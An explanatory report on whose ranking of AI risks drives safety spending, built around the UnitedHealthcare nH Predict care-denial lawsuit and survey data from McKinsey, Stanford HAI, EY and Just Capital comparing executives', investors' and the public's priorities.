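# Whose ranking of AI risks drives safety spending: deployers, users, the public and regulators

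## Who runs an AI system, who is exposed to it, and what ranking its risks means

AI risk prioritisation means ranking the possible harms of an AI system to decide which should get limited money and staff time first. Executives, users, members of the public and regulators often rank these harms differently. The differences matter because firms make most of the spending decisions, while many of the harms fall on people outside the firm.

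### An insurer, its software and the people around it

UnitedHealthcare is one of the three largest sellers of Medicare Advantage plans, the private alternative to the US government's health insurance for older people. The government pays the insurer a set amount per member, so every day of care the insurer approves reduces what it keeps. When a member leaves hospital still needing daily nursing or therapy, a sister company, naviHealth, reviews whether the plan will pay for a nursing facility and for how long. Its staff use nH Predict, a program that compares the patient with similar past patients to estimate, among other things, the length of the stay.

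Patients and bereaved families sued in November 2023. They allege that the program took the place of physicians and that staff had to follow it under threat of being fired (US District Court for the District of Minnesota, *Memorandum Opinion and Order*, 2025). UnitedHealth Group states in its *Defendants’ Memorandum in Opposition to Plaintiffs’ Motion to Compel Discovery Responses* (2026) that about 2,000 care coordinators, who are nurses, therapists and similar professionals, use the program's estimates to plan discharges and time their reviews. According to the company, the coordinators can approve care but cannot refuse it, and some 122 physicians make every denial without relying on the program. The judge dismissed most of the claims because federal Medicare law overrides them. The remaining question is whether the insurer broke its written promise that clinical staff and physicians make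 the decisions. No court has answered it yet. The suit was still in its pretrial stage in September, when the US District Court for the District of Minnesota (2026) moved the plaintiffs' deadline for naming experts to October.

A patient may be refused care she needs and then have to go without it or pay for it herself. Gene Lokken, the 91-year-old whose estate leads the suit, had broken a leg and an ankle. Potter (2026), a critic of the insurance industry, writes in *No, the UnitedHealth AI-Denial Lawsuit Isn't New* that the insurer covered about 19 days of rehabilitation and that Lokken's family then paid for nearly a year of care until he died. In a July letter to the insurer, two members of the Senate Permanent Subcommittee on Investigations (2026) cited a federal inspector general's finding that the insurer had reversed 99.7% of the appealed denials of admission to nursing facilities.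 This figure is evidence about the review process but only weak evidence about nH Predict, because the data come from June 2024, a year after coordinators, by the company's account, stopped using the program for admissions. People who appeal may also have stronger cases than people who do not.

The coordinators are also at risk. Potter, drawing on earlier press reports, describes a 2023 target of keeping stays within 1% of the days the program projected, and says staff who missed it could be disciplined. Automation can also reduce the number of reviewers. In January 2019, planners at CVS, the pharmacy chain that owns the insurer Aetna, expected 16% more approval requests in the division that handles Medicare Advantage and 9% fewer clinicians to review them, according to the Senate Permanent Subcommittee on Investigations' *Refusal of Recovery* (2024).

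Harm can also reach bystanders. Lokken's relatives paid, although they neither belonged to the plan nor operated the software. The Subcommittee's staff also mention Bristol Hospital in Connecticut, which cut 60 positions in 2024 and whose president blamed delays in payment. Nothing ties those cuts to AI, but they show that an insurer's decisions can affect people well outside its plans.

The firm can make the opposite mistake and pay for a stay the patient did not need. It can also face lawsuits and investigations over a wrongful refusal. It holds medical records that thieves want. Bloomberg Law's *UnitedHealth Stuck With Provider, Patient Suits Over Data Breach* (2025) describes litigation over a breach of millions of people's personal information at another of the group's subsidiaries. AI did not cause that breach, but nH Predict draws on the records of about six million patients, so a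 system like it adds to the data a firm has to protect.

### Who holds which role

A **developer** is an organisation that builds an AI model or system, in this case naviHealth. A **deployer** is an organisation that uses an AI system in its own operations, products or services, as UnitedHealthcare does through naviHealth. An **end user** is a person who operates or talks to the system directly, such as the care coordinator in this case. An **affected party** is anyone the system can harm, whether or not they use it or know it exists. Here that includes the patient, the relatives who pay and the coordinator, who has a target to meet. Patients become end users when they deal directly with the software, as they would with an insurer's chatbot. A **regulator** is a public body with legal power over how firms build or use a system. The main regulator here is the Centers for Medicare & Medicaid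 Services (CMS), the federal agency that sets the rules for these plans.

Each role describes a relation to one particular system, and a person or organisation can hold several roles. UnitedHealth Group owns both the developer and the deployer. Becker's *Judge orders UnitedHealth to hand over documents in AI coverage denial case* traces nH Predict to naviHealth, a subsidiary of Optum that the group renamed Home & Community Care in 2024. NaviHealth also reviews care for competing insurers, so a rival such as Humana can deploy software it did not build. A coordinator is both an end user and an affected party. The regulator also pays the plans it polices, so it has a stake in what they cost as well as in how they treat patients.

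The EU's AI Act draws similar lines in its definitions, which appear in the European Commission's *Article 3*. A "provider" develops a system, or has someone develop it, and markets it or puts it into service under its own name. A "deployer" uses a system "under its authority", except for personal, non-professional purposes. *Subject Roles in the EU AI Act* (2025) counts six main categories of actor in these definitions and examines how an organisation can move from one to another. The Act's text in AGORA, an archive of AI laws, shows that it also applies to "affected persons" in the Union, but the final list of definitions omits the term. An earlier draft, which Digital Policy Alert reproduces, had defined it.

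Researchers who survey opinions on AI risk have had to define for themselves who runs an AI system and who is exposed to it. For *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, Saeri, Graham and colleagues (2026) ran a Delphi study, in which 272 experts answered anonymously over three rounds and saw one another's reasons. The researchers separated AI users from "affected stakeholders", who need not use the system: members of the public, consumers, and employees subject to AI decisions.

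### Three questions behind one word

Someone who "ranks" risks may be answering any of three questions.

One question in ranking AI risks is how bad a harm would be. The AI Act defines risk as the combination of the probability of harm and its severity, so this question has two parts. A very severe harm that almost never happens can rank above or below a moderate one that happens daily, depending on whether the respondent considers probability.

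A ranking of AI risks can also depend on how relevant the harm is to the person or firm doing the ranking. Saeri and colleagues call this vulnerability and divide it into exposure, meaning how far someone's people, operations and assets depend on AI, and sensitivity, meaning how much they would suffer if the hazard occurred. Relevance varies between deployers even when the software is the same. *Unmitigated*, a later study of corporate disclosures by Saeri, Graham and colleagues (2026), gives the hypothetical example of a hospital and a retailer that use the same image model. The hospital uses it to look for skin cancer and may miss more cases on darker skin. The retailer uses it to check returned goods and may lose money to fraudsters who have learned to fool it.

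The international risk management standard ISO 31000, as Saeri and colleagues summarise it, advises firms to order risks by impact weighted by likelihood and allocate effort in proportion to expected harm. That is a sensible start, but it leaves out the cost of prevention. If one harm is cheap to prevent and another is nearly impossible to prevent, a budget in proportion to expected harm wastes money on the second. Which safeguards to fund first therefore also depends on what each one costs, how much harm it would remove and what the firm already has in place.

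One person can rank the same risks in three different ways without contradicting herself. Suppose a risk manager at an insurer like UnitedHealthcare considers three failures: the plan ends a stay the patient still needs, thieves copy the patient records, or the plan pays for a stay the patient does not need. Her three rankings might look like this.

| Question to the risk manager | Highest | Middle | Lowest |
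|---|---|---|---|
| How bad would it be? | Stay ends too early | Stolen records | Unneeded stay |
| How relevant is it to the company? | Unneeded stay | Stolen records | Stay ends too early |
| What deserves the next dollar? | Stolen records | Stay ends too early | Unneeded stay |

A stay that ends too early can kill someone, so it ranks first for severity. Unneeded stays rank first for relevance to the company because they recur every week and the plan pays for each in full, whereas few patients who lose cover appeal or sue. Stolen records rank first for the next dollar if, say, one system still lacks a basic login control that would cost little to add. A second physician's opinion on early discharges costs more for each harm it prevents, and existing reviewers already catch most unneeded stays. Different costs or controls would change the bottom row but not the top row.

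This makes survey results easy to misread. Respondents to a question such as "which AI risks concern you most?" have to choose among the meanings themselves, and two groups may choose differently. A patient and an insurer could agree that an early discharge is the most serious failure and still rank the risks in opposite orders, because each was thinking of its own losses. Even specialists' answers shift with the wording. In the Delphi study, overreliance on AI ranked eighth among the experts' top concerns and twentieth by severity, though only experts in a given risk rated its severity.

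### What people say and what they pay for

A **stated** ranking comes from what people say in a survey or a company report. An observer infers a **revealed** ranking from what they do, such as where a firm puts its budget and controls, or which breaches a regulator pursues.

Stated rankings are easier to collect but less trustworthy, because companies know that investors and regulators read their reports. Saeri and colleagues point out that a company may manage a risk without disclosing it, for instance to protect a competitive advantage, or may mention a risk as a formality and do nothing about it.

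Firms' decisions reveal how they rank risks, but the records usually stay inside the firm. The Senate Subcommittee's majority staff saw some because they obtained more than 280,000 pages of documents from three insurers. In 2019 CVS tested a model that would approve some requests for inpatient care automatically. Analysts ran it at two settings, one to "Maximize savings" and one to "Maximize auto-approvals". They counted as a "Mistake" any automatic approval that staff thought the company should have refused. For Medicare Advantage members, the first setting had a mistake rate of 1.5% and saved about $3.6 million, while the second had a rate of 2.1% and lost more than $400,000. The test counted only errors that cost the insurer money. This may be partly because of the design, since CVS maintained that its tools could not issue final denials. In March 2022 CVS set aside a plan to require fewer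 prior approvals because the lost savings were "too large to move forward", a decision that is harder to explain by the tools' design.

UnitedHealthcare's records are more ambiguous because the emails fit two readings. In December 2022, a working group there discussed how machine learning might identify denials that patients were likely to appeal. An employee described the aim as making the correct decision early. The Subcommittee's staff thought the discussion suggested that the company cared more about denials likely to be appealed than about wrongful denials in general.

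Spending is an unreliable guide to what a firm considers important. A large cybersecurity budget may reflect the price of security tools or a legal duty, and a small budget for some other harm may mean that the remedy is cheap or that nobody has noticed the problem. The best evidence pairs spending with the reasons people gave for it at the time. The plaintiffs in Minnesota are seeking roughly this kind of evidence. The US District Court for the District of Minnesota's *Order* (2026) requires UnitedHealth to hand over documents on its AI Review Board's oversight of nH Predict, on the incentives of the staff who make care recommendations, and on the savings it projected in post-acute care. The company had argued that the board's work was irrelevant to the case.

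Regulators also reveal their priorities, partly through the information they demand. CMS collected each insurer's overall denial rate but not its rates by type of care. Between 2019 and 2022, UnitedHealthcare's overall rate barely changed, from 7.3% to 7.6%, while its rate for care after a hospital stay rose from 8.7% to 22.7%. An agency that collects only overall rates cannot act on a rise in denials for one type of care. The senators' letter of July 2026 asks for much of the missing information, including denials by type of facility, how many reviewers are physicians, and every complaint about algorithms or AI.

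### Costs that land on someone else

A **mitigation** is an action that makes a harm less likely or less severe, such as a second physician's review before a plan ends a stay. **Safety spending** is the money and staff time that a firm puts into mitigation, and firms often report it as "responsible AI" spending. It can be hard to separate from other spending. A physician who reviews a case at naviHealth may use the same paid time to protect the patient from a wrong refusal and the plan from an unnecessary bill.

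An **externality** is the part of a harm's cost that falls on others rather than on the firm responsible. If the decision to end Lokken's cover was wrong, its cost included the year of care that his family bought. Unless an appeal or a court makes the insurer repay them, the insurer records only a saving. A firm does bear some of the cost of the harm it causes, through appeals, lawsuits, fines and members who leave, and the fraction it bears is its cost share. Saeri and colleagues see a form of moral hazard wherever the people most exposed to a risk are not the ones best placed to reduce it.

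The same company can face the opposite arrangement in another line of business. Many large US employers pay their workers' medical claims themselves and hire an insurer to administer the plan, so a mistaken approval costs the employer money. *Kraft Heinz, Ralph Lauren among large employers suing UnitedHealth* (Emerson, 2026) reports that a group of these employers sued UnitedHealth in October 2026 over claims that they say it should not have approved. The report does not mention AI, but the employers rank wrongful approvals high for the same reason that Medicare patients rank wrongful refusals high, which is that each group bears the loss from that kind of error.

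When deployers, users, the public and regulators rank AI risks differently, a firm that bears little of a harm's cost has little financial reason to put that harm first in its safety spending, although professional duty, reputation or law may still move it to do so. Complaints, consumer panels, liability and mandatory incident reporting are proposed ways to change the firm's ranking. They would either bring a neglected harm to the attention of whoever sets the budget or make the firm pay more of the harm's cost.

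## What deploying firms rank highest and what they spend on

Among companies that use AI, inaccurate output and cyberattacks are the AI risks most often named as relevant. Few companies name job losses or environmental damage. Detailed figures come from a survey by the consultancy McKinsey and Stanford HAI, a research institute at Stanford University. McKinsey's *State of AI trust in 2026* (2026) reports that about 500 organisations answered between December 2025 and January 2026. The respondents came from many industries and regions, and all were directly responsible for, or had expertise in, AI governance, risk management or AI investment decisions. They know their firm's safeguards better than most of their colleagues do, but some are in effect assessing their own work.

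The full results appear in Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026), a yearly compilation of AI data. The survey has no responses from China, and the published results do not separate firms that build AI models from firms that only deploy them. Respondents indicated which of 15 risks they considered relevant and which their organisation was actively mitigating, but they did not rate how severe each harm would be for the people affected.

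### The order of the risks

| Risk | Relevant (%) | Change since 2024 (points) | Actively mitigating (%) | Mitigating ÷ relevant |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Inaccuracy | 74 | +14 | 71 | 0.96 |
| Cybersecurity | 72 | +6 | 61 | 0.85 |
| Regulatory compliance | 63 | 0 | 53 | 0.84 |
| Personal privacy | 54 | −6 | 44 | 0.81 |
| Intellectual property infringement | 51 | −6 | 40 | 0.78 |
| Autonomous or unintended actions | 44 | new in 2025 | 29 | 0.66 |
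| Organisational reputation | 37 | −8 | 29 | 0.78 |
| Explainability | 36 | −4 | 23 | 0.64 |
| Equity and fairness | 30 | −4 | 22 | 0.73 |
| Resource misuse | 27 | new in 2025 | 18 | 0.67 |
| Workforce displacement | 16 | −4 | 11 | 0.69 |
| Environmental impact | 14 | −2 | 6 | 0.43 |
| National security | 12 | +1 | 6 | 0.50 |
| Physical safety | 7 | +1 | 5 | 0.71 |
| Political stability | 4 | −3 | 3 | 0.75 |

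The last column gives the fraction of concerned firms that say they are acting, assuming every firm that works on a risk also considers it relevant. That fraction is 0.96 for inaccuracy and 0.43 for environmental impact. The ratios at the bottom of the table are imprecise because they rest on few firms and rounded percentages. Only about 20 of the 500 firms called political stability relevant, and because of rounding alone, the true ratio could be anywhere between 0.56 and 1. The ratio for environmental impact is low even allowing for rounding, which cannot raise it above about 0.48.

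McKinsey singles out intellectual property and privacy as areas where action lags especially far behind awareness, with gaps of 11 and 10 percentage points. But the published shares show wider gaps for explainability, at 13 points, and for autonomous or unintended actions, at 15, such as an AI agent misusing a tool or taking a step that nobody asked for.

Firms' exposure to that last risk is growing quickly. *The state of AI in 2026* (Tinkoff, Van der Veken and colleagues, 2026) covers a separate McKinsey survey of 1,719 people in May and June. Among respondents at organisations with revenue of at least $1 billion, 40% said their organisation was scaling up AI agents in at least one business function, up from 27% a year earlier.

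Firms may rank a risk low because it is not relevant to how they use AI, rather than because they neglect it. That may be why most leave physical safety off their list, but workforce displacement is harder to explain this way. Only 16% of firms called it a relevant risk, yet 39% of the respondents Tinkoff and colleagues describe expected AI to reduce their own organisation's headcount within a year. The two figures come from different samples and questions, so they do not show that the same firms contradicted themselves. But managers asked about risks to the business have little reason to list job cuts, which save the employer money even though the people who leave lose out.

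Firms do not rank risks simply by who is harmed, however. Reputational damage hurts the company itself, yet it ranks seventh and has fallen eight points since 2024. Privacy ranks fourth, although the people whose data is leaked suffer much of the harm. Data protection law probably explains part of privacy's rank, because it gives firms their own reason to worry about other people's data.

Stanford HAI's *Artificial Intelligence Index Report 2025* (2025) found a similar order in a survey that Stanford researchers ran with Accenture, another consultancy, in January and February 2025. The survey covered 1,500 organisations in 20 countries, each with revenue of at least $500 million. Respondents could select any of 14 risks. They most often selected privacy and data risks (65%), followed by reliability (59%), compliance (56%) and security (52%). Societal risks, such as threats to political stability,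 drew 26%, and environmental risks 22%. Privacy and security swapped places compared with the McKinsey results, but the same broad groups of risks ranked highest and lowest.

### What changed since 2024

Inaccuracy rose from joint third place in 2024 to first. The share of firms calling it relevant rose from 60% to 74%, and the share mitigating it rose from 55% to 71%. For cybersecurity, relevance rose six points and mitigation rose eight. Relevance fell six points for both privacy and intellectual property, but mitigation fell only two points for privacy and rose two for intellectual property.

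Small changes in the table deserve little weight. The 2024 survey had 759 respondents and the later one about 500. Even if both had been random samples, chance could move a typical share by about five percentage points, and the declines for fairness, explainability and workforce displacement are no larger than that. A different mix of firms could produce larger shifts. McKinsey also added two risks to the list, which may have drawn some answers away from the older ones.

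For several risks lower in the table, the change in mitigation is uncertain because Stanford HAI's two editions give different figures for 2024. The 2025 edition put the share of firms mitigating explainability risks at 31% and fairness risks at 26%, while the 2026 edition put them at 26% and 29%. By the 2025 edition's figures, the share has since fallen by eight points for explainability and four for fairness. By the 2026 edition's, it has fallen by three and seven. The 2026 edition also implies that 9% of firms were mitigating physical safety risks in 2024, when only 6% considered them relevant. The 2025 edition reported that, in every category, fewer firms were mitigating the risk than considered it relevant, so at least one of these figures must be wrong.

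### Why firms seem to act on what worries them

The 15 risks appear in almost the same order in the relevance and mitigation columns. The only differences are two ties in the mitigation column, one between unintended actions and reputation and the other between environmental impact and national security. The rank correlation, which is 1 when two orders match perfectly, is 0.998. Even so, the survey is only weak evidence that firms direct their effort to the risks they consider most relevant.

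The two rankings match partly because few firms would report working on a risk they consider irrelevant, so the share of firms that consider a risk relevant limits the share that work on it. For example, only 14% considered environmental impact relevant, so even if all of them had acted on it, it would still have ranked below fairness, which 22% reported working on. Relevance shares range from 4% to 74%, so the two rankings would look much alike even if firms followed up on their concerns quite unevenly.

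The same people also answered both questions. A manager who runs a cybersecurity programme is likely to consider cybersecurity relevant and to know what the firm does about it, but she may know nothing about the firm's emissions. A respondent who has just called a risk relevant may be reluctant to admit that the firm is ignoring it. An independent check would use the ranking from one group and the record of controls or spending from another.

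"Actively mitigating" has no published minimum, either, so a one-page policy could count as much as a team that tests every system before release. Stanford HAI listed 55% of firms as mitigating inaccuracy in 2024, but McKinsey's *Insights on responsible AI from the Global AI Trust Maturity Survey* describes the same firms as "investing in" reducing it. A firm can mitigate inaccuracy without setting aside any money, for example by telling staff to check a chatbot's answers.

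Senior executives may not know which safeguards suit which AI risks. The accounting and consulting firm EY asked 975 of them to match five risks with appropriate controls, and *How can responsible AI bridge the gap between investment and impact?* reports that 12% matched all five correctly. Chief risk officers did about as well (11%), and chief executives did worse (6%). EY decided which answers were correct, so the test partly measures agreement with EY. The results still suggest that when an executive says the firm is mitigating a risk, this is poor evidence that the risk has shrunk.

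Results also depend on whom a consultancy asks. Tinkoff and colleagues surveyed people at all levels of their organisations, and no more than 56% of respondents reported mitigating any one risk, either among the firms that profited most from AI or among the rest. In the survey of governance and investment specialists, 71% reported mitigating inaccuracy. Specialists may be better informed, or more inclined to see their own work as effective. The broader survey also split cybersecurity into two entries, which may have lowered the figure for each, but it kept inaccuracy as a single entry.

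The survey's methods are only partly public. The appendix to Stanford HAI's 2026 report notes that McKinsey weighted an earlier general survey by each country's share of world output, but it gives no response rate, weighting or questionnaire for the responsible-AI survey. Without these, outsiders can't tell how closely the 500 organisations resemble deployers in general, or whether firms with active programmes were more willing to answer.

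### How much firms plan to spend

Responsible AI budgets grow with company size, but more slowly than revenue. The table shows the percentage of firms in each revenue group that expected to invest each amount. The last column combines the two highest spending bands.

| Annual revenue | Under $1m | $1m–5m | $5m–10m | $10m–25m | $25m or more |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Under $1bn | 40 | 40 | 13 | 5 | 2 |
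| $1bn–10bn | 22 | 37 | 20 | 12 | 9 |
| $10bn–30bn | 12 | 32 | 22 | 21 | 13 |
| $30bn or more | 3 | 15 | 23 | 18 | 41 |

Four in five of the smallest firms expected to spend less than $5 million, while 22% of the largest expected to spend $50 million or more. The median firm among the largest expected to spend between $10 million and $25 million. Its revenue is at least $30 billion, so its budget is at most about 0.08% of revenue. A company with $500 million in revenue would spend a larger share, 0.2%, if it budgeted $1 million.

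These figures describe planned spending in a broad category. The question in the 2024 survey covered capital and operating costs over the following year. Stanford HAI's examples include hiring specialists, building or buying technical systems and paying for legal services. Some of this spending makes harm less likely, and some helps the firm document compliance or prepare for disputes. A company could also report higher spending by relabeling part of its existing security budget as responsible AI, without improving anyone's protection.

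The figures also do not break down spending by risk. A firm could report mitigating both cybersecurity and fairness risks while spending almost its whole budget on cybersecurity. The relevance and mitigation shares therefore show how many firms consider a risk relevant or mitigate it, but not how much each firm spends on it.

It is also hard to judge whether the budgets are large relative to how much AI firms use. Tinkoff and colleagues found that 28% of respondents' organisations devoted more than a tenth of their information and communication technology budget to AI, and that 60% expected AI investment to grow over the next year, but they give no such share for safety. All these amounts come from respondents' answers to consultancies, which did not check them against company accounts. The results also combine developers with deployers, so they cannot show how much a company that builds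 models spends on making them safe.

McKinsey reports that organisations investing $25 million or more in responsible AI have more complete practices and are far more likely to attribute over 5% of their operating profit to AI. It presents this spending as a source of value, but company size could also explain the results. Forty-one per cent of firms in the top revenue group planned to spend that much, against about 2% in the bottom group, so the comparison is largely between very large companies and everyone else. Profits from AI may also fund the safeguards, rather than result from them.

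Firms attribute mostly commercial benefits to their responsible AI policies. In the 2026 report, 36% of respondents credited the policies with better business operations and 30% with greater customer trust, while 25% reported fewer incidents. Sixteen per cent thought the policies had slowed product launches, and 19% thought they had sped them up. A firm that values its programme mainly for efficiency has no obvious reason to extend it to harms that don't disrupt its operations.

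### Who is in charge, and what holds firms back

Organisations most often give responsibility for AI governance to departments that already handle security and legal risk. Information security has the main responsibility in 21% of organisations, risk or compliance in 19%, dedicated AI governance roles in 17%, data and analytics in 13%, engineering in 8%, legal in 6%, and internal audit or ethics teams in 5%. Another 5% have no designated owner, down from 9% in 2024. Risk and compliance departments gained the most, rising six percentage points against three for dedicated AI governance roles, although Stanford HAI emphasises a move from data teams towards the dedicated roles.

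This distribution fits a ranking with cybersecurity and compliance near the top, though it does not show which came first. A firm may give the job to its security department because it fears attacks, but putting that department in charge may also mean the firm hears mostly about attacks. Customer care hears directly from customers badly affected by a system, but it has the main responsibility in only 1% of organisations. What it learns must therefore usually pass through another department before it can affect the budget.

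Organisations with a clear owner for responsible AI report more developed practices. McKinsey scores these practices on a four-level scale, from basic foundations to a comprehensive programme, and the average score rose from 2.0 to 2.3 between the two surveys. Firms that gave the task to a dedicated AI role, or to internal audit and ethics, averaged 2.6, compared with 1.8 for those with no accountable department. The scores come from the firms' own answers, and a company that takes responsible AI seriously would probably both appoint an owner and rate itself higher.

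When asked what impedes responsible AI measures, 59% of respondents named gaps in knowledge and training, up eight percentage points since 2024. Another 48% named limited resources or budgets, 41% regulatory uncertainty and 38% technical limitations. Fewer named organisational resistance (26%) or a lack of executive support (14%). These answers suggest that most leaders approve of the work but their firms lack the skills or money to do it.

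The list of possible obstacles did not include a weak financial case, so the survey cannot show whether firms hold back because most of the harm would fall on someone else. "Resource or budget constraints" could cover both a firm that has no money to spare and one that has decided to spend it elsewhere. A separate question about obstacles to scaling up AI agents did include unclear or insufficient business value, and 32% chose it. Security and risk concerns led that list with 62%, which suggests that managers readily describe a risk as an obstacle when it threatens a project the company wants to expand.

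Sixty per cent of respondents said that the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main privacy law, influences their responsible AI practices, down from 65% in 2024. Forty-three per cent cited the EU's AI Act, up two points. Of two voluntary standards new to the survey, 36% cited ISO/IEC 42001, an international standard for managing AI systems, and 33% cited the AI Risk Management Framework from NIST, the US standards agency. The share citing the OECD's AI principles fell from 21% to 16%.

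The share of respondents naming a US presidential executive order on AI rose to 21%, even though the government had revoked the Biden-era order in early 2025. Respondents may have had a later order in mind, or been recalling rules that shaped their programmes in the past. Either way, the share who name a law is only a rough measure of its effect on budgets.

The share of organisations reporting no regulatory influence at all fell from 17% to 12%, and regulatory compliance remains the third most widely recognised risk. McKinsey nevertheless sees a move away from compliance as a motive, because the reported influence of some frameworks has declined. Unlike most of the other risks listed, compliance is a risk that firms face because a legislature has prohibited some other harm, such as the misuse of personal data. A law can therefore move a harm up a company's list, under the name of compliance,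 without changing managers' views of the harm itself. The GDPR does this for privacy but not for job losses.

### What firms say AI has already cost them

EY (2025) asked executives about losses rather than priorities. Its anonymous online survey covered 975 senior executives in 21 countries, each with some responsibility for AI at an organisation with annual revenue above $1 billion. The press release gives the fieldwork dates as August and September 2025 in one passage and July and August in another, and counts 11 executive roles in one place and 10 in another. These inconsistencies do not affect the results, but they suggest limited care in reporting them.

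Ninety-nine per cent of the companies reported financial losses from AI-related risks, and 64% lost more than $1 million. EY estimates the average loss at $4.4 million, which it calls conservative, and the total across the sample at $4.3 billion. The average loss would equal 0.44% of sales for a company with $1 billion in revenue.

EY has a commercial interest in these findings because it sells assurance and consulting services, and its article urges companies to adopt oversight committees, independent assessments and other governance measures. This doesn't make the figures false, but it is a reason to ask what counted as a loss, especially since only 8% of organisations in McKinsey's survey reported an AI incident. A firm can lose money on an AI project without causing an incident, but differences in definition must explain much of the gap between 8% and 99%.

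A survey of 1,500 senior executives by Infosys, which sells technology services, produced a much lower estimate. According to the trade publication CIO Dive, 95% of respondents had experienced at least one "problematic incident", a slightly smaller share than in EY's survey, but the average loss was about $800,000 over two years. EY's losses cover a single year, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *UK Firms Lose Average of £2.9m to AI Risk*, which reports the answers of the 100 British firms in the sample. EY's annual average is therefore about 11 times as high as Infosys's. Larger companies in EY's sample might account for some of the difference. Both surveys support the conclusion that AI failures often cost large firms money, but neither gives a dependable figure for how much.

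The most common risks in EY's results were breaches of AI regulations, which had affected 57% of companies, setbacks to sustainability goals (55%) and biased outputs (53%). Legal liability and reputational damage were less common. Compliance also ranks high in McKinsey's survey, but only 30% of respondents there considered fairness relevant and only 14% environmental impact.

Differences in wording may explain much of this. In the British results, the sustainability problem is high energy use that affects a company's own goals. That can mean missing a target the firm has announced or paying more for electricity, whereas "environmental impact" suggests damage to everyone else. Similarly, an executive asked about AI risks may regard a biased output as a faulty product and count it as inaccuracy. The same harm can thus seem central or marginal to a company depending on whether the question presents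 it as a problem for the firm.

EY also links losses to weak controls. Companies that had lost more than $10 million reported having, on average, 4.5 of the 10 controls that EY considers correct, compared with 6.4 for companies that had lost $1 million or less. Companies with defined responsible AI principles had experienced 30% fewer risks than those without. This pattern could mean that controls work, or that firms with many ambitious AI projects have more to lose and have not yet built controls for all of them. A single survey cannot separate the two explanations, because EY did not follow companies before and after they introduced a control.

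Even so, most firms seem set to spend more. Nearly all respondents to a survey by OneTrust, which sells governance software, planned to increase their governance budgets, according to Cybersecurity Dive. Infosys's respondents also believed, on average, that they were investing too little in responsible AI.

It is less clear whether a company's own losses would justify a larger budget. In McKinsey's survey, 59% of firms with revenue between $1 billion and $10 billion planned to spend less than $5 million on responsible AI. EY found an average company loss of $4.4 million, so a $5 million programme would have to prevent more than that each year to pay for itself through avoided losses alone. Existing safeguards may already be preventing larger losses that no survey records, so the true return could be much better. EY counted only companies' own losses, so its total excludes losses borne by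 customers or workers.

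## What users and the public rank highest, compared with executives

American executives, investors and members of the public all rank "safety and security" as their top worry about AI. They disagree more about how much firms should spend on the people AI harms, and most about money for workers who lose their jobs to it.

Most of this evidence comes from Just Capital, a US non-profit that polls Americans on how companies should behave and ranks companies. Since autumn 2025 it has asked all three groups many of the same questions about once a quarter. It also offers a tool that lets companies compare themselves with public expectations, so it has some interest in finding that companies fall short.

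| Fieldwork | Adults | Investors and analysts | Corporate leaders |
|---|---|---|---|
| September to November 2025 | 2,052 | 98 | 111 |
| January 2026 | 1,000 | 100 | 103 |
| April 2026 | 1,000 | 102 | 105 |
| July 2026 | 1,000 | 128 | 104 |

The corporate leaders are mostly top executives, and in the first three rounds all worked at organisations with at least 500 employees. Because there are only about 100 of them, chance could plausibly explain a gap between leaders and the public of up to roughly ten percentage points. That threshold assumes random samples, which these are not.

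The samples also changed. The first investors surveyed were attendees at a charity's investment conference, while a research firm recruited the later ones. According to Just Capital's *Spring 2026 American Public, Investor, and Corporate Leader Perspectives on Responsible AI* (2026), the January public sample left out people who neither use AI nor care about it, about 28% of the population. The share of the public highly concerned about safety fell from 53% to 47%. The new sample would account for the whole fall, without any change in opinion, if 68% of the people it left out were highly concerned.

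### What each group worries about

In January 2026, Just Capital asked all respondents to rate four concerns from 1 to 10. The table gives the percentage of each group that rated each concern 8 or higher.

| Concern | Public | Investors | Corporate leaders |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safety and security | 47 | 50 | 52 |
| Social stability | 43 | 38 | 35 |
| Environmental harm | 36 | 40 | 43 |
| US competitiveness | 27 | 18 | 32 |

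Every gap between leaders and the public is under ten points. In the middle of the list, the public ranks social stability, which covers lost jobs, lower wages and inequality, above environmental harm, while leaders rank it below. But the differences are small enough that another hundred executives might have ranked the two in the opposite order.

The agreement on safety is also less informative than it looks, because Just Capital defined safety and security so broadly: preventing accidents, misuse "or other harmful consequences" of AI systems. An executive worried about hackers and a parent worried about a chatbot's advice to a teenager could both have given it a high score.

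Safety has been the top concern in every round. Just Capital's *AI Safety Outranks Competitiveness as Top Concern*, which announces the July results, reports that all three groups still worry more about safety than about the United States falling behind. Investors' views have changed the most. The share of investors highly concerned about social stability fell from 58% in autumn 2025 to 38% in January, then rose to 55% in April, though the change of sample may explain the drop.

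### Which safety threats seem worst

The groups differed more clearly when asked about specific threats. In Just Capital's *American Public, Investor, and Executive Perspectives on Responsible AI Deployment* (2025), respondents ranked five safety risks. Among corporate leaders, 65% ranked disinformation first or second and 49% ranked malicious use that high, compared with 21% for loss of control over AI and 15% for environmental impact. The gap was wider among investors, with 66% for disinformation and 64% for malicious use, but only 12% each for loss of control and environmental impact.

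The public spread its answers much more evenly, with four of the five risks each drawing about 43%. Each person put two risks in the top places, so the five shares must add up to 200%, which leaves around 28% for the fifth risk. Loss of control and environmental impact therefore both ranked higher with the public than with executives, at least one of them by roughly 20 points.

The ranking cannot support Just Capital's conclusion that the public sees all the risks as equally concerning. The totals would look just as even if a quarter of people feared disinformation above all, another quarter feared hackers above all, and so on. A company trying to respond to "the public" would then face several groups with different priorities.

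In January Just Capital moved environmental harm to the broader list of concerns and offered seven threats instead of five. New entries included inaccurate outputs, data breaches and the erosion of human oversight. All three groups again ranked misinformation and malicious use as the top two, and loss of control dropped down the list. Just Capital suggests that people had become more realistic about near-term risks. But anyone worried about losing control of AI could now choose "erosion of human oversight" instead, so the longer list alone may have caused the drop. By April, concern about loss of control had risen again.

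Human control ranks near the top when Americans have to choose among AI issues. A March 2026 survey of 2,012 adults used maximum difference scaling, in which people see a few items at a time and pick the most and least important, so they cannot call everything important. Just Capital's *The Public Wants to Believe in Corporate AI* lists the three highest priorities as preventing harm, deception and manipulation; keeping humans in charge; and protecting personal data. Respondents also ranked using AI for advances in health, education and engineering above worries about jobs and the environment.

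### Jobs and the environment

In January, 72% of corporate leaders expected companies' use of AI to have a negative effect on unemployment, compared with 57% of the public. The two groups differed on how AI would affect jobs. Asked for the most likely outcome over the next two to three years, 30% of the public chose large-scale job losses, compared with 13% of leaders. More than half of the leaders expected fewer entry-level jobs, with higher skill requirements.

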